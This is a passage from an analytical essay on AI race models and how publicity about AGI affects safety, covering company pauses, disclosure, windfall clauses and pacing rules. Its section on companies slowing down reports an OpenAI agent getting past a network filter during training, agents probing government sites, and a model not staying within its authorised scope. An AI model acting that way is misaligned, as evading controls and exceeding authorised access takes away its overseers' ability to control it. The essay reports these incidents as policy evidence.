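Nobody has measured them for AI. Laboratories share some evidence, such as public benchmarks, but disagree even about how fast AI is advancing. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

When a rival's enmity is uncertain, publicising AGI's strategic value can do harm even if nobody believes the claim. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by 0.3 and must choose its precautions first. Someone then announces that AGI will be decisive. The leader doesn't believe this, but thinks there is an even chance that its rival does, and that belief would raise the rival's enmity to 0.75.

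- If the leader keeps its safety at 0.6, an unconvinced rival stays behind, but a convinced one overtakes with a safety of just under 0.3. The leader's expected payoff is about 0.375.
- If the leader cuts its safety to 0.4, neither kind of rival overtakes, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.4.

The leader therefore cuts safety, and the risk rises from 40% to 60% even if the rival was never convinced. If the leader instead wrongly assumes that a convinced rival is unconvinced, the rival overtakes it and the risk is about 70%.

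### Companies that slowed down alone

Several companies slowed down on their own in 2026, although people often take race models to mean that nobody will. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, in addition to its two-week pause. Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

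In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

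Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Reuters reported Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5.5 (*Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and 9to5Google reported Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon (*Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

So companies do slow down alone, but short pauses are a weak test of the models because they only slightly reduce a company's chance of winning. In Gan's baseline, each month of delay divides a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A two-week delay would lower its chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 32.5%, and a six-month delay to 24%.

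The OpenAI pauses also followed failures in the company's own systems. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that a firm slows down regardless of what its rival does if the hazard is high enough. The pauses don't show that a company would slow down because of a general warning about AGI. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. If that takes months and rivals continue to release models, the September pause could become a better test, because it would be much harder to argue that pausing did little to set OpenAI back.

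### Five announcements

The models predict quite different effects for different kinds of news:

| Announcement | Armstrong and colleagues | Tan | Gan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI brings exclusive power | More risk, because enmity rises | Earlier deployment | Faster development | Pacing requires rivals to see each other's progress sooner |
| Its benefits will be shared | Less risk if losers expect more than a fraction 1 − e of the gain | Later deployment, unless AGI's total value rises too much | Slower development, on the same condition as in the 2013 model | Pacing is harder if faster progress benefits every firm |
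| It may be uncontrollable | Less risk, because a worse disaster lowers enmity | No change if disaster is only worse; later deployment if it is likelier | Slower development if delay reduces the danger | Restraint, if the hazard looks high enough |
| A rival is close | More risk if the leader had thought it was further ahead | No prediction, because the players are equal | No prediction | Pacing is possible if the hazard is high enough |
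| A rival has stopped | No prediction, because nobody can stop | Waiting, unless deployment pays even without a rival | Others slow down partly | The firm stops too if its profit growth is below the hazard |

Only the claim about exclusive power has a harmful effect in all four columns. That makes it the best-supported worry about publicity, although the models share too many assumptions to count as four independent pieces of evidence.

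The models differ most on the effect of news that a rival is close. In the 2013 race model, it makes a leader less careful, while firms that can respond to each other may use it to keep pace. Stafford and colleagues add that close rivals are safer than distant ones when enmity is high, but more dangerous when it is moderate. Someone who publishes a comparison of national AI programmes can't know which case applies.

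### Advice on what to disclose

Armstrong and colleagues advise sharing knowledge of capabilities only when µ and enmity are both low, but this is hard to follow without measurements of either. They also expect outsiders to have only limited control over what competitors know. Since their advice is about capabilities, it gives no direct reason to avoid publicising AGI's strategic value.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think disclosure should depend on the stage of the race. Early on, when decisiveness is low, they want capabilities to be public so that weak laggards stop cutting corners. In the final stages, they think it is safer to keep capabilities private. Their advice for the early stage relies on the reversal, which may come from a shortcut in their solution. Their advice for the final stages doesn't rely on it, but it conflicts with pacing, because rivals can't respond to capabilities they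 can't see. They acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible.

They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may add risk needlessly if it is unfounded. Writing in 2023, they gave the example of excitement over language models and pointed to experts who thought human-level AI was still decades away. That premise is now out of date. IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. These forecasts may be wrong, and the companies have an interest in them, but an official can no longer dismiss them as media hype. The warning about false certainty still holds, because competitors may think the race is more decisive than it is if people exaggerate how surely more computing power leads to AGI.

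In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom argues that openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good for both present and future people. He is more worried about openness about source code, science and possibly capability, because a leader with close rivals can't pause without losing its lead. A government that explains how it would share AGI's benefits is being open about its goals. But advertising what AGI would do for the first state to build it may give rivals a reason to hurry, even if the government reveals no techniques.

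Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that both race rhetoric and the race itself could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They look for other ways to frame AI development, though they accept that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes in strategy. Changing the rhetoric would therefore not end the competition, but it might keep hostility from rising further than the facts justify.

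Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the claim about power but conclude that it is a reason not to race. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race would make great-power war and loss of control more likely and would undermine liberal democracy. A state that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance has a reason to attack before that happens. None of the four models in the table includes such an attack, so they may overstate how attractive racing is to a government that understands this argument.

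Governments may not think it through, however. The Internet Governance Project argues that many people in AI policy want to believe both that AI could destroy humanity and that their country must win a race to build it. Telling them both things evidently doesn't determine which one they act on.

### What silence can still achieve

Staying quiet about AGI's strategic value can no longer keep it secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. In September 2026 the US president and the heads of six companies signed an accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title.

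More publicity can only slightly raise the risk from competitors that already think losing would be nearly as bad as disaster. Suppose two competitors with µ = 1 and public capabilities think losing is 90% as bad as disaster. The 2013 formulas give a risk of 63%, and further claims about the prize can't raise it above 67% as long as losing is no worse than disaster. But if the competitors came to expect that a loser would keep half the value of winning, the risk would fall to 42%. Correcting exaggerated fears of losing could therefore lower the risk by more than further claims about the prize could raise it.

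When competitors are not yet convinced that losing would be ruinous (e = 0.5), the same race has a risk of 42%, and persuading both sides could add up to 25 percentage points. Discretion therefore still has some value with governments that have not decided whether to enter the race, and with officials who regard AI as an ordinary industry. But one researcher who avoids the subject achieves little while company executives and heads of state discuss it in public.

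Saying nothing about AGI's strategic value also has a drawback, because anyone who wants governments to prepare common limits has to explain why AGI matters enough to limit. A reasonable compromise is to describe the danger and the uncertainty fully, but not to call the advantage exclusive or permanent without evidence. The models do not support going further and misleading people about the prize. A competitor that discovered the deception might also doubt the accompanying warnings.

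### Sharing the prize

Governments and companies could change what competitors stand to gain instead of controlling what they believe. One way is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 and Bova and colleagues analyse.

A pledge to give away part of the prize makes winning less valuable, so it may seem odd that companies would sign. They gain because a safer race gives each of them a better chance of getting anything at all. In the earlier example, the doubled prize raised enmity to 0.75. If competitors consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster, the formulas give these results with µ = 1 and public capabilities:

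| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Each competitor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 0.27 |
| 45% | 42% | 0.36 |
| All of it | 0% | 0.60 |

Before they know who is ahead, both competitors would do best to pledge everything, but a leader who turns out to have a large margin may regret it. In this example, a leader ahead by more than 0.45 would be better off without the full pledge, and the lead is that large in 30% of races. With the 45% pledge, the leader would want to withdraw in only 15% of races. Bova and colleagues find more generally that firms rarely want to back out when they learn each other's capabilities.

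A windfall clause works better for profits than for strategic power. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize and give part of it away. A state can share revenue or medicines, but it can't give away 45% of a military advantage without losing what made the advantage decisive. The clause might therefore offset the effect of publicity about AGI's commercial value and do little about the effect of claims that AGI would determine the balance of power.

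### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, explores a bargain that might suit states better. The leader shares some technical knowledge, and in return the laggard promises not to pursue one particular technology. If the leader breaks its word, the laggard can resume racing, and the knowledge it has gained helps keep that threat credible. Such a bargain can work where a promise of payment would not be credible, and it doesn't require perfect monitoring.

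But when the rewards for coming first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. If publicity makes AGI look more valuable, the pact may therefore work in fewer situations.

This also complicates current American policy. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the US lead, and joint work with China on guidelines for managing rapid AI progress. A longer lead gives the United States more time for safety work, but it could also make the gap too large for a pact. Sharing knowledge is also dangerous if it helps the laggard develop the technology it promised not to build.

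### Limits on everyone's speed

Restraint by one laboratory reduces risk much less than a rule for all of them would. When one of the three laboratories in Gan's model cuts its capability research to almost nothing, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring.

Companies may want such a rule for selfish reasons. Bueno de Mesquita explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. He and his colleagues also see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed, which could make private competitors more cautious.

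*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. According to IFP, it argues that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to pace is a good response. IFP notes that the letter gives little specific justification for any of these claims. The letter combines several of the announcements in the table, because it makes the prize look nearer and the danger greater, and rivals learn from it that many people inside the leading companies would like to slow down.

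IFP proposes a fairly mild form of pacing, less demanding than Gan's common rule. Governments would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Developers that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now. The proposal depends on thresholds and verification tools that don't yet exist.

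The United States and China have agreed to talks that could provide an opening for the letter's request, but they have not agreed on how fast to develop AI. The next exchange is due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At about the time the talks were agreed, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes arguments that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI and proposals for alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

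The White House Accord of 29 September has more signatures from people who can stop a training run. It calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and lets each company choose its speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns. The accord leaves open the possibility that later laws might codify these steps, but codifying them would still leave speed unregulated. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force," as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).
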